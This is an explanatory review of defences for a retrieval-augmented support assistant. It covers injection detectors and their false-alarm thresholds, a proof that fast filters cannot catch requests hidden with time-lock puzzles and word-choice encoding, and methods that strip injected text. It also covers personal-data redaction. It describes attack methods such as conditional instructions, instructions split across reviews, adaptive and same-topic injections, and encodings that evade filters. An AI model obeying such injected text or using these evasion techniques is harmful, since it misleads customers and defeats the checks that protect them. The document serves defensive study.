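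DeFuse did poorly because of its threshold. So many harmless texts scored almost the maximum that the researchers couldn't set a threshold that flagged about 1% of them, and had to use one that flagged only 0.1%. When they allowed 5% false positives, attack success fell to 3.0%. This is the best figure in the study, but the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard had a much stricter false-positive limit, so it doesn't show that DeFuse is better. At 5%, the router company would lose about 50,000 harmless chunks from an index of a million.

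Taking the highest score of many windows also makes long documents more likely to cause false alarms. If each of N windows has a probability p of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the probability for the whole document is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A 500-word document has 98 windows, so a 1% false alarm rate per window would become about 63% per document if the windows were independent. They overlap, so they are not independent, but the researchers found the same pattern. The company would have to choose the threshold using chunks of the length it stores.

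Szczepaniak and colleagues tested DeFuse on new wording by keeping 30% of the sentence patterns, conditions and other components out of training. DeFuse caught 88.0% of attacks made from these unseen components, with a false positive rate of 4.7%. This is good evidence that a detector can generalise beyond the phrases in its training data. However, the attackers' goals were the same in training and testing, and nobody rewrote the conditions specifically to avoid DeFuse.

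DeFuse learned what harmless text looks like from the emails of Enron, a failed energy company, and the researchers tested it on other emails, encyclopedia articles, web pages and government reports. Router manuals may be a harder test than any of these because they contain far more conditional instructions, such as what to do if a light turns red. The company should include plenty of these instructions among its harmless examples, or the detector may learn to flag troubleshooting pages.

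Detection seems to complement training the generator to resist attacks. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, stopped all the immediate attacks on the live agent but still carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones. The retrained detectors reduced both kinds of attack but eliminated neither. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that adding a condition makes an instruction less recognisable to the generator as a command, but also makes the sentence longer and easier for a detector to pick out.

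### A proof that some prompts cannot be filtered

Better training data would not remove every limit on what filters can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast filter can recognise all harmful prompts. The theorem concerns prompts that lead a model to produce harmful output, a broader category than prompt injection.

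The proof depends on time-lock puzzles. A sender can lock a message in such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computing that nobody can shorten by adding more machines. The standard version starts with a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a random number r. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. Someone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first computing

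e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then rᵉ mod n. Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n is 77 and e is 1,024 mod 60, which is 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Without the primes, a solver has to square ten times to reach the same answer. A real puzzle uses enormous primes and a very large t. Cryptographers believe that no general shortcut exists, but they haven't proved it.

The theorem starts with a program G that writes varied, innocent prompts. It states that there are an attacker's program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, but no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish them from G's prompts.

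The proof has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits to anyone without time to solve the puzzle.
2. G′ uses these bits to write an innocent prompt. Programs like G choose each word partly at random. If two words are equally likely, for example, a 0 could select the first and a 1 the second. G′ writes in the same way as G but takes its random choices from the locked message.
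3. M′ knows how G chooses words, so it can work backwards from the prompt to the bits. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it could also distinguish the locked message from random bits, which the first step rules out.

A filter that can't distinguish these hidden attacks from innocent prompts must flag almost the same share of each, so its recall on the attacks is about equal to its false positive rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent prompts, it would catch about 1% of the attacks.

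Ball and colleagues also considered filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. They used watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in text by controlling a model's random choices. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can use the same method to hide a harmful request that will survive any fast filter limited to those edits. This result is narrower than the main theorem because it doesn't cover edits that destroy the watermark, and no known watermark survives every possible edit. Removing invisible characters changes a prompt very little, for example, but rewriting it completely might destroy the hidden request.

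### What the theorem implies for ordinary attacks

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters with no access to a model's internal workings cannot alone make it safe. They write that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Gluch says emphatically that outside filters cannot align a model.

The researchers admit that M′ behaves in a contrived way. It searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, spends a long time solving it and then follows whatever instruction it finds. But they argue that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which a flaw once considered theoretical led to the theft of more than $60 million. They also argue that a regulator's filter would have to work for every model, including a badly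 behaved one.

The revised paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments with two content-safety filters and 1,097 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and between 66% and 88% of the encoded versions, depending on the encoding. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts and between 78% and 92% of the encoded ones. A filter that is less capable than the generator can therefore miss harmful prompts in practice. However, these encodings are much simpler than a time-lock puzzle, and they look strange, unlike the prompts in the proof, so a filter could decode or block the common ones.

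The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that certain attacks exist against a certain model. It doesn't predict what share of ordinary attacks a filter will miss. Rai's detector and the retrained versions of Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard flagged far more attacks than harmless texts, which would be impossible if every attack were like those in the proof. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which uses the theorem to support its case, acknowledges that related results on verifying a model's safety are similarly limited, because they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

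Both positions are compatible. The theorem is a good reason to reject any promise that a small, fast filter will stop every attack on every model, but not to do without a filter or to expect a particular error rate from one. It also doesn't rule out an input filter with as much computing power as the generator. Quanta's suggestion that any defence can always be bypassed goes further than this part of the proof.

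Computing power is probably not the router company's main obstacle. The sentence in the ticket is in plain English, and a small detector has plenty of time to process it. A larger detector would interpret it better, but the words alone don't show whether the company really moved its refunds page. The company can find that out by checking who wrote the text and comparing the address with its list of approved sites.

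## Removing injected instructions and keeping the rest of the document

Once the filter has flagged the router company's ticket, it could quarantine the whole text, but the ticket may contain something useful. Suppose it includes an employee's reply that credit card refunds take up to ten working days, which no help page mentions. A customer whose refund seems late needs that reply. Stripping would delete the sentence about the outside web address and keep the rest.

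Quarantining a whole document discards more legitimate text as documents get longer. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards a 50-page financial report because of one injected sentence. A RAG system can limit the loss by withholding only the affected chunk, but that chunk may be the only one that contains the answer to a query.

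### Why stripping is harder than flagging

A filter can flag a chunk without locating the injected instructions, but it has to locate them to remove them and keep the rest. Removing too little may leave text that still redirects the generator, and removing too much may delete the information needed to answer the query.

Sentence boundaries don't always show where injected text begins and ends. One sentence in the ticket could state the ten-day limit and then give the assistant an instruction, so deleting the whole sentence would also remove the limit. Injected text can also continue after the instruction. If the next sentence describes the outside address as the new refunds page, deleting only the instruction leaves a false statement that the generator could repeat.

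A fixed rule can set where the removed text ends. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents that uses patterns to find text addressed to the agent, then removes everything from that clause to the end of the tool's output. This catches an instruction that runs on for several sentences. In a support ticket, however, the employee's reply usually comes after the customer's message, so if the message contains an injected instruction, the rule would delete the reply too.

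### Deleting sentences or copying out the instruction

Chen and colleagues tested two ways of removing injected instructions on the same 900 TriviaQA documents they had used to test detectors. In the first, a program splits a flagged document into sentences, runs the detector on each one and joins the sentences that pass.

In the second method, called extraction, a language model copies the injected instruction out of the document. A program then deletes the longest stretch of the document that also appears in the copy. Even if the model makes something up, the program can delete only words that are in the document. But if the model miscopies a word halfway through, the longest match covers only part of the instruction, and the rest stays in the document.

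To train the extraction model, the researchers put each instruction at the start, middle and end of a document, which gave about 57,000 examples. The loss for each example is

L = −[ln p(first token) + average of ln p(each token) + ln p(last token)]

The middle term is the usual loss for training a model to write a given text. The other two give extra weight to the first and last tokens, which mark where to cut. The training set contained no clean documents, so the model never learned to leave a document unchanged. The filter should therefore run the model only on documents that a detector has flagged.

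The removal rate is the share of documents that no longer contain the injected instruction after processing. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the five attack styles for each position of the instruction.

| Method | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence by sentence, DeBERTa | 79.88–100% | 97.22–100% | 82.66–100% |
| Sentence by sentence, Qwen2 1.5B | 96.33–98.22% | 94.66–98.11% | 96.66–98.88% |
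| Extraction, Qwen2 1.5B | 61.66–94.33% | 42.33–91.11% | 94.66–100% |
| Extraction, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.88–87.77% | 42.22–87.55% | 74.55–96.88% |

The Qwen2 extraction model removed at least 94.66% of instructions at the end of a document but as few as 42.33% of those in the middle, with the lowest rate for attacks that include a fake reply. The model was trained only on bare instructions and removed 91.11% of those from the middle, so unfamiliar wording around the instruction probably caused much of the drop. The larger Llama model did not perform better.

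Checking each sentence was more consistent, at least with Qwen2. DeBERTa was the better detector on whole documents but missed more single sentences at the start and end. A company that wants to check documents sentence by sentence should first test its detector on single sentences.

The removal rate takes no account of what else the filter deletes, so a filter that deleted every document entirely would score 100%. The attack success rate, measured after the generator has answered, is more informative about security. Here are the averages over the five styles with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, DeBERTa as the detector for both documents and sentences, and Qwen2 for extraction:

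| Defence | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.4% | 47.8% | 77.4% |
| Sentence by sentence | 2.4% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Extraction | 9.1% | 17.5% | 1.5% |

Without a defense, the generator is most likely to obey an injected instruction at the end of a document, which is also where extraction works best. Sentence checking and extraction have different weaknesses, so it may help to check sentences first and then run extraction if the detector still flags the remaining text.

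Stripping also makes false alarms less harmful, because when the detector wrongly flags a document, the filter removes a sentence or two instead of the whole text. Despite DeBERTa's false alarms on clean TriviaQA documents, Llama 3.1 answered 80.00% of questions correctly with either stripping method, compared with 80.11% without one. The harm could be greater for the router company, because a language model can answer some trivia questions without the documents but can't give the company's refund policy reliably unless it receives the text. A line about holding down the reset button also looks more like an injected instruction on its own than in the middle of a manual.

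### Instructions that cross sentence boundaries

In *PromptLocate*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to find injected text more precisely. Several of them also built DataSentinel, the detector that prompts a model to repeat a random key. PromptLocate works in three steps.

The program first divides each sentence wherever the meaning changes sharply. It compares the embeddings of neighbouring words and starts a new segment when their cosine similarity falls below zero. In a test with attacks inserted at random positions, 72% of the segments that contained injected text contained nothing else, compared with 55% when the program split the text only at sentence boundaries.

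In the second step, PromptLocate looks for the injected instruction. Checking each segment separately works badly because a fragment of an instruction often looks harmless. DataSentinel missed 81% of the segments with injected text, and a version retrained on fragments still missed 63%. PromptLocate therefore checks growing groups of segments, all starting from the beginning, to find where the text first looks contaminated.

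Suppose a document has 16 segments and the detector can recognise the instruction only once the 11th is included. The program checks the first eight segments (clean), then the first 12 (flagged), the first ten (clean) and the first 11 (flagged). After these four checks, it removes segment 11 and repeats the search until the detector passes the remaining text.

The third step looks for material that accompanies the instruction, such as text that the attacker wants the model to process. The detector can't see this material because it contains no instruction. The program takes the segments after an instruction and tests whether the first few of them make the later ones less likely:

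inconsistency = ln P(later text | earlier text) − ln P(later text | earlier text and suspect segments)

GPT-2, a small language model, computes the probabilities. If the result is positive, the later text follows more naturally without the suspect segments, so the program removes them as long as the detector does not flag the remaining text.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, with GPT-4o as the agent:

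| Workplace | Attack success before | Attack success after | Task score, no attack | Task score, under attack | Task score, after stripping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 65% | 0% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Travel | 54% | 6% | 65% | 37% | 63% |
| Slack | 92% | 5% | 90% | 62% | 71% |
| Workspace | 23% | 6% | 68% | 30% | 63% |

Removing the injected text restored most of the agent's performance in three of the four workplaces. In Slack, the method found only 73% of the injected words, and the remaining words seem to have interfered with the user's task even though the attacks mostly failed.

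The group search also helps when an attacker splits an instruction between documents. In another experiment, the researchers split an instruction across three consecutive product reviews and mixed in seven genuine ones. When the retrained detector checked each review separately, it missed 32% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine ones. With PromptLocate's second and third steps, those rates fell to 2% and 1%. The router company could similarly treat each ticket as a segment and trace the customers who wrote the flagged tickets.

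PromptLocate takes 5.8 seconds per text on a fast graphics processor, but it only has to run on flagged text. If the detector flags 2% of a million chunks, processing those 20,000 chunks would take about 32 hours, so the method is better suited to checking documents as they enter the index than to running while the system answers live questions.

The method also depends heavily on its detector. An attack that the detector misses never reaches PromptLocate. After a false alarm, the search keeps deleting text until the detector no longer flags the document. DataSentinel is prone to false alarms on long documents, so the company would need to check how much ordinary text the search removes from its help pages.

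Even when removal works well, developers face what Jia and colleagues describe as a dilemma between discarding every contaminated text, which denies the user an answer, and using a recovered text that may contain traces of the attack. For an assistant that only answers questions about routers, using the recovered text is often reasonable.

### Finding the cause of a bad answer

Sometimes the first sign of trouble is a wrong answer. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) describe a method for finding the text that caused it. The method is meant for use afterwards, so it can't protect the first customer who receives the answer, but an employee can use it to find what to remove from the index.

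The system saves the prompt for every question. When someone reports a bad answer, it hides part of the retrieved text, runs the generator again and checks whether the answer changes. It begins with the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer and hides just the matching words. If that fails, it tests up to five chunks, then up to five sentences in the most influential chunk, then up to 12 shorter phrases. Finally, it repeatedly halves the best candidate until it has done six rounds or reached four characters.

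Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the company refunds faulty routers only within three days. If hiding one ticket changes the answer, and hiding just one sentence of that ticket also changes it, that sentence is probably the source. The test identifies text that influenced the answer, whether true or false, so someone still has to check the company's real policy.

Cui and Liu tested this method on knowledge poisoning, which instruction detectors miss. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines the share of selected characters that the attacker had planted with the share of planted characters that the method selected. A perfect score is 1. Average scores for the five kinds of attack ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder set.

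The method needs the wrong answer to start from and assumes that one or a few continuous passages caused it. If the generator combined several tickets into a false claim, that claim would be harder to trace. Removing the passage may change which chunks the retriever fetches, so the company should ask the question again after rebuilding the index.

### Keeping what is relevant

A filter can also select the text that helps answer the question and drop the rest, without having to recognize attacks.

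SONAR, a system by Datta and colleagues, removes retrieved sentences that don't fit the user's request, along with closely related neighbours. It finds them with a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, comparing each retrieved sentence with the request and with nearby sentences. The researchers report attack success close to zero. Because the model only outputs scores, an injected instruction can't make it carry out a task, though an attacker can still try to manipulate the scores.

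Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, drop the search for attacks altogether. Their program splits the retrieved text into sentences and merges short ones until each span has at least 50 characters. An embedding model turns the question and every span into vectors of length 1. The program then looks for a set of spans C with a high value of

score(C) = MI(C) − α × Var(C)

The first term rewards similarity to the question. MI stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under a simplifying statistical assumption, it becomes

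MI(C) = −0.5 × ln(1 − sim²)

where sim is the cosine similarity between the question and the average direction of the spans in C. The second term penalises sets whose members are unlike one another. Var is the average squared distance between each span and that average direction, and α sets the size of the penalty. The researchers use 0.4.

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation, though real embeddings have hundreds. In this example, the question is at 0 degrees, two relevant spans are at 20 and 30 degrees, and an injected span is at 80 degrees.

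The relevant spans have an average direction of 25 degrees, so sim is cos 25° = 0.906 and MI is −0.5 × ln(1 − 0.821) = 0.861. Each span lies 5 degrees from the average, so the variance is 0.008. The score is 0.861 − 0.4 × 0.008, or about 0.86.

Adding the injected span moves the average direction to 42.7 degrees. Sim is then 0.735, MI is 0.388 and the variance is 0.204. The score falls to 0.388 − 0.4 × 0.204, or about 0.31, which favors leaving the span out.

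The program gives each span a weight because trying every possible set of spans would take too long. Even 40 spans form about 1.1 trillion sets. The weights start equal and add up to 1, and the program adjusts them 20 times, each time in the direction that most improves the score. In the example, the first adjustment changes them from 0.333 each to about 0.338, 0.337 and 0.325. The program then keeps the k spans with the highest weights, sorts them from highest to lowest weight and tells the generator to answer using only those spans.

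The value of k matters more than the formula suggests, because the score alone would favour very small sets. The span at 20 degrees scores 1.07 by itself, while the two relevant spans together score 0.86. Phan and colleagues set k at 5 for short texts and 40 for long ones. If a text has no more than k spans, the program keeps all of them, including any injected ones. The router company should therefore run the selection on all four retrieved chunks together, because a short ticket processed alone could pass through unchanged.

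### How well selection worked

Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions from SQuAD, with five styles of attack. One of these, the topic-transition attack, leads from the document's subject to the injected task through a natural-looking conversation. They then lengthened the same documents to about 4,000 words each. In a separate test, the attacker knew the method and all its settings, and planted text on the document's subject in two places.

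The table lists accuracy first and attack success second, with Llama 3.1 70B as the generator. Chen and colleagues developed the trained filter.

| Defence | Short texts, fixed attacks | Short texts, adaptive attacker | Long texts, fixed attacks | Long texts, adaptive attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39.43% / 70.49% | 13.69% / 90.20% | 29.91% / 75.53% | 2.88% / 98.85% |
| Question repeated after the text | 68.19% / 29.39% | 79.97% / 16.28% | 69.94% / 25.47% | 58.50% / 39.77% |
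| Trained filter | 68.99% / 0% | 6.20% / 0% | 72.05% / 0% | 23.20% / 0% |
| MINE | 91.93% / 0.55% | 85.45% / 4.76% | 89.25% / 0.43% | 65.13% / 23.20% |

On short texts with fixed attacks, MINE kept accuracy at 91.93% and let 0.55% of attacks succeed. The trained filter stopped every attack, but its accuracy was only 68.99%. Most of that gap comes from topic-transition attacks, on which the filter's accuracy fell to 4.03%. Its training data contained no gradual transitions. On the other four attack styles, it averaged about 85%, against 92% for MINE.

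MINE also barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 92.51% to 92.22%. On long clean texts, MINE and the generator together took 0.78 seconds per question, compared with 2.06 seconds for the trained filter and the generator, partly because MINE passes much less text to the generator.

Much of MINE's benefit comes from ranking spans by similarity to the question. Keeping the top five gave 84.29% accuracy and 7.64% attack success on short texts. The rest comes from considering the spans together. With a smaller generator, removing the variance penalty raised attack success from 0.46% to 11.96%, so a span that is unlike the other evidence seems to be a useful warning sign.

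With the adaptive attacker, the attack success rate against MINE on long texts rose to 23.20%, and MINE's accuracy fell to 65.13%. Keeping 40 spans instead of five may have left more room for injected text. The trained filter still allowed no attacks, but Phan and colleagues explain that this was because it discarded the text needed for the answer. MINE is the better choice if the assistant has to remain useful, but an attack success rate of nearly one in four is far too high for an assistant that can take sensitive actions.

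### Injected text on the same subject

The router company's malicious ticket is on the same subject as the customer's question. In the two-dimensional example, this is like moving the injected span from 80 degrees to 25. Adding that span to the two relevant ones then raises the score from 0.858 to 0.859, so MINE would probably keep the sentence about the outside web address and might put it near the top of the prompt.

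Other stripping methods also struggle when an attack matches the language of the document around it. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) built 122 tasks from real company filings, federal rules, medical abstracts and similar documents, and had a language model write an injected passage for each in the vocabulary of the field. Without a defence, 25.4% of the attacks succeeded. Paraphrasing the whole document lowered this only to 24.6%, although it had cut attack success by 55–84% in Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents. Paraphrasing also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 91.8% to 82.8%.

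Pai's own system, PARSE, first lists the facts in a document and scores each sentence for signs of injection. It rewrites high-scoring sentences heavily, leaves low-scoring ones alone and checks that every listed fact is still there. Attack success fell to 15.6%, and the agent completed 86.9% of legitimate tasks. PARSE stopped 12 of the 31 attacks that had worked without it, but the agent completed six fewer tasks. The drop in attack success is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's seven comparisons. Putting markers around the retrieved text reduced attack success to 18.9% with no loss of completed tasks, so the evidence for the more elaborate system is weak.

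The fact check could even help an attacker. If the ticket states that the refunds page has moved, PARSE may list this as a fact that must be kept. SPILLWAY has a narrow rule for a similar problem, which removes claims that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account details. The router company could similarly remove web addresses and phone numbers from tickets unless they are on an approved list.

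### Tables, code and procedures

Splitting text into sentences works for ordinary prose, but Phan and colleagues warn that tables, code and data files can produce spans too large to separate an injected instruction from the legitimate content around it. A table explaining the router's warning lights might become a single span, and the filter would have to keep or delete all of it. To apply MINE to the output of software tools, the researchers had to add a splitter that also divides text at the commas between data fields. With that and other changes, attacks succeeded 0.12% of the time with one model and 2.06% with another.

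If resetting the router takes eight steps and the filter keeps five spans, the customer may get incomplete instructions. MINE also orders the spans by weight, which could place step six before step two. The researchers restored the original order for tool output, and the company should do the same for help pages. It should also treat a numbered list as one unit, even though this would make an injected step harder to remove.

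### Answers that need several passages

Selection by relevance relies on useful passages resembling the question and each other, but they often don't when an answer has several parts. For example, a customer might ask whether a router that stopped working after a power cut qualifies for a refund. The answer could depend on the refund policy, a warranty exclusion for electrical damage, and a troubleshooting page on how to tell whether the power supply has failed, even though the troubleshooting page may not mention refunds.

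In the worked example, the span at 80 degrees was an injected instruction. If the troubleshooting passage had been at 80 degrees instead, the calculation would have been the same, and the program would have dropped that passage too.

The long-text test doesn't measure this risk. Phan and colleagues included a question only if one short passage could answer it, and surrounded that passage with machine-written text that left out the answer, so a selector does well if it finds that passage. Before adopting MINE, the router company should collect real questions whose answers draw on two or three pages and compare the assistant's answers with and without the filter. Raising k would keep more of the necessary passages but would also let in more injected ones. Another option is to split the question into parts and select spans for each, so that the troubleshooting passage competes with other text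 about power supplies instead of text about refunds.

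## Removing personal and confidential details

A ticket with no injected instructions can still be unsafe to put in a prompt. Suppose the employee's reply about credit card refunds includes the customer's name, address and account number. The next customer needs only the sentence about the ten working days, but the generator receives the whole reply and may repeat the personal details. The filter can redact those details instead of withholding the whole ticket.

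### Which details are sensitive, and who receives them

Names, home addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, and identifiers such as account and passport numbers point directly to a person. Credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services, can give anyone who reads them access to an account. Business secrets are the hardest to find because they have no fixed form. A ticket might mention a private discount for one large customer in a sentence that looks like any other.

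The same text can be sensitive in one place and harmless in another. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a phone number in a public directory with one in a medical record. The router company's support number should stay on its help pages, but a customer's number in a ticket should be removed.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redacting Personal Data* that each prompt containing these details also leaves copies with the model's provider, in the application's logs and in the traces that developers keep for debugging. The company has to protect every copy and eventually delete it under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Redacting the finished answer would hide the address from the next customer but not from the provider, so redaction belongs before the generator, like the check for injected instructions.

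An outside redaction service creates the same problem, because it receives the original text. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) note that the law restricts this kind of data sharing by hospitals and banks, and they recommend open models that an organisation can run itself.

A retrieval system needs both redaction and access control, which decides whether a user may retrieve a document. A logged-in customer who asks about her refund needs the amount and date from her ticket, so redacting them would ruin the answer. A stranger should not retrieve that ticket, even with her name removed, unless the company has decided to share what it learned from it. The retriever should search only documents that the user may read, and the filter should redact the ones that many users share. The filter should redact credentials in every document. The company should also change any password it finds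 in a ticket, because redaction doesn't remove it from older copies.

### From a ticket to placeholders

Suppose a ticket from Ana Ruiz (an invented customer) reads: "Ana here. My neighbour Tom Becker, 14 Mill Road, took in the new router. His number is 212-555-0147." Yashwant and colleagues describe a procedure that would redact it in five steps:

1. **Known people.** The ticketing system already records who opened the ticket, so the program searches for that person's full name and each part of it, ignoring capital letters. This finds "Ana".
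2. **Patterns.** Regular expressions, which describe sequences of characters, find details with a fixed format, such as the phone number and the street address. Some patterns also check the surrounding words. For example, a date counts as a date of birth only after a label such as "DOB", so the date of a purchase stays.
3. **Unknown people.** A named-entity recogniser, a small model trained to mark names in text, finds Tom Becker, who is in none of the company's records.
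4. **Merging.** The program sorts the spans by where they start, with longer ones first, and skips any span that overlaps one it has already accepted.
5. **Placeholders.** Each distinct value gets a numbered label, such as PERSON_1 or PHONE_NUMBER_1.

The numbered placeholders let the generator tell Ana from her neighbour, which a single label such as REDACTED would not. But the program treats "Ana Ruiz" and "Ana" as different values, so she would appear to be two people in a ticket that used both. This happens in the researchers' example, where a man's first name gets a different number from his full name. The company can avoid this by giving every part of the account holder's name the same placeholder. Doing the same for other people is riskier, because two people in a ticket may share a first name.

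The merging rule can also leave part of a detail behind. If the recogniser wrongly marks "Tom Becker, 14" as a name, that span starts before "14 Mill Road", so the program skips the address and "Mill Road" stays in the text. Removing everything that either span covers would fix this.

Numbered placeholders cause a further problem in a RAG system, because one prompt contains chunks from several documents. If the company redacts each ticket separately, every ticket has its own PERSON_1, and the generator may treat two customers' complaints as one person's. The application can prevent this by renumbering the placeholders when it assembles the prompt. Giving each customer one permanent number across the index would also keep people distinct, but it would make customers easier to identify by linking everything they have written.

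The application can restore real values in the answer if it keeps a table of what each placeholder stands for. That table needs as much protection as the original tickets.

### How many details get through

Yashwant and colleagues tested four versions of this procedure on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 sensitive values. All four applied the rule for known people to the applicant, and they differed mainly in how they found the other sensitive values. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, uses a name recogniser from spaCy, a language-processing library.

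| Design | Sensitive values caught | Median time per résumé |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy's recogniser for names, patterns for the rest ("fast hybrid") | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The fast hybrid is the best choice of the four. It takes 13.48 ms, which is 0.15% of the 9.12 seconds that a typical language model call took in the researchers' records. All four designs kept all 600 business terms that had to stay, such as skills and employers.

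Patterns alone missed 100 values, the name of the one referee on each résumé. Each résumé had nine sensitive values, so the patterns caught 88.9% of them. This rate depends on how many other people a document mentions. If each résumé listed three referees, each with a name and a phone number, the same patterns would catch ten of 13 values, or 77%.

The perfect scores also depend heavily on the test documents. The résumés averaged 523 characters, shared one layout and used only five different referee names. The rule for known people covered the applicants, so those five names were the recogniser's only test on strangers. The researchers also had to add a list of exceptions because the recogniser took the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. They expect all four designs to miss some details in real text. Text from other countries or in other languages causes more errors. Garza and colleagues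 note that patterns for American phone numbers don't fit British ones, and that a recogniser trained on English does poorly on Spanish.

RedactionBench is a much harder test. Its 200 documents are up to ten pages long and cover 11 categories, including emails, medical records, program code and server logs. About half began as real documents, and language models wrote many of the invented details in them. A typical document has 108 marked spans.

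Brynjólfsson and colleagues labelled the spans by hand as either mandatory or contextual. A redactor should always remove mandatory details, such as a login key, while the right treatment of contextual ones depends on circumstances that the document may not reveal. The benchmark's measure is

R-Score = mandatory details covered / (all mandatory details + penalties)

Covering half of a detail earns half a point. Redacting harmless text normally adds one penalty point, or two if the redaction fills the whole gap between two details. Removing a contextual detail normally earns nothing, but removing only part of it adds a penalty. Suppose an email has ten mandatory details, and a redactor removes eight completely, half of a ninth, and two harmless words elsewhere. The redactor's score is 8.5 / (10 + 2), or about 0.71.

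That is also the average score of the best of the 35 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows it beside GPT-5.4 and three smaller models built to find personal details:

| Model | Emails | Code | Logs | All documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gretel GLiNER | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
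| OpenMed PII | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the résumé results, because a low R-Score can come from removing too much text as well as from missing sensitive details. But a perfect redactor would score 1, and even the best model scores well below that. Newer versions of the large models may do better. The weak scores on logs should concern the router company, because customers often paste their router's log into a ticket.

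Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to redact passages from some of the ordinary documents, excluding code and logs. The volunteers' majority decisions scored 0.77 on 48 documents, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5.4 on the same set. On average, the volunteers removed 89.4% of mandatory details but only 47.7% of contextual ones. Some removed nearly every contextual detail and others hardly any. The company therefore needs its own written rules on details such as a customer's town or the date of a fault, because its employees are unlikely to agree on what to remove without them.

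### Before indexing or at question time

Redacting documents before they enter the index keeps personal details out of it and adds no delay to answering questions. If the company's million chunks average 3,000 characters each, nearly six times the length of the résumés, and processing time grows in proportion to length, the fast hybrid would need about 21 hours to redact them.

The disadvantage is that any mistake affects every later answer until someone corrects it. The company also has to keep the originals somewhere secure, because it will need to redact them again if its privacy rules change. Placeholders may also make documents harder to find. Sadani and Kumar (2026) argue in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* that placeholders destroy the text's usefulness for retrieval, and instead replace each detail with a consistent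 fake one of the same type.

Redacting at question time lets the company change its rules immediately, and the redactor can remove details that become sensitive only when several chunks appear together. But every customer waits longer, and anyone who breaks into the index gets the original text.

*A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2026) compares redacting stored documents with redacting the finished answer, using 800 news articles, emails and court cases. The balance between privacy and usefulness depended on which was redacted. Replacing personal details with type labels preserved the content of summaries better than asking a language model to rewrite the text or invent substitutes. But the researchers told the retriever which document to search, so the experiment didn't test whether the labels make the right document harder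 to find.

*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a support assistant for Romania's Agency for Financing Rural Investments that searches 15,073 old tickets along with official documents, then drafts database commands for technicians to check and run. Before indexing, a masking program replaced usernames, tax numbers and project codes with placeholders labelled by type, making 64,701 replacements across 81% of the tickets.

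After masking and re-indexing, the assistant passed 23 of 27 automatic checks on its answers, up from 20. According to Mușetoiu, the model had been copying a previous applicant's real identifiers into new commands, and with placeholders in the old tickets it wrote reusable templates instead. The newly passed checks were the ones on drafting database commands, which fits this explanation.

The improvement is less convincing because the higher score followed the second of two rounds of masking, so the comparison was probably between lightly and heavily masked tickets, not between original and masked ones. Mușetoiu also discovered later that in both runs the software had silently cut off the beginning of long prompts, including the assistant's rules and the best-matching documents. Masking changes the length of a ticket, so it could have changed what the software cut. Three extra passes out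 of 27 is also a small difference for a model whose answers vary between runs. The result is only weak evidence that masking helps an assistant of this kind, though it is good evidence that masking need not harm one.

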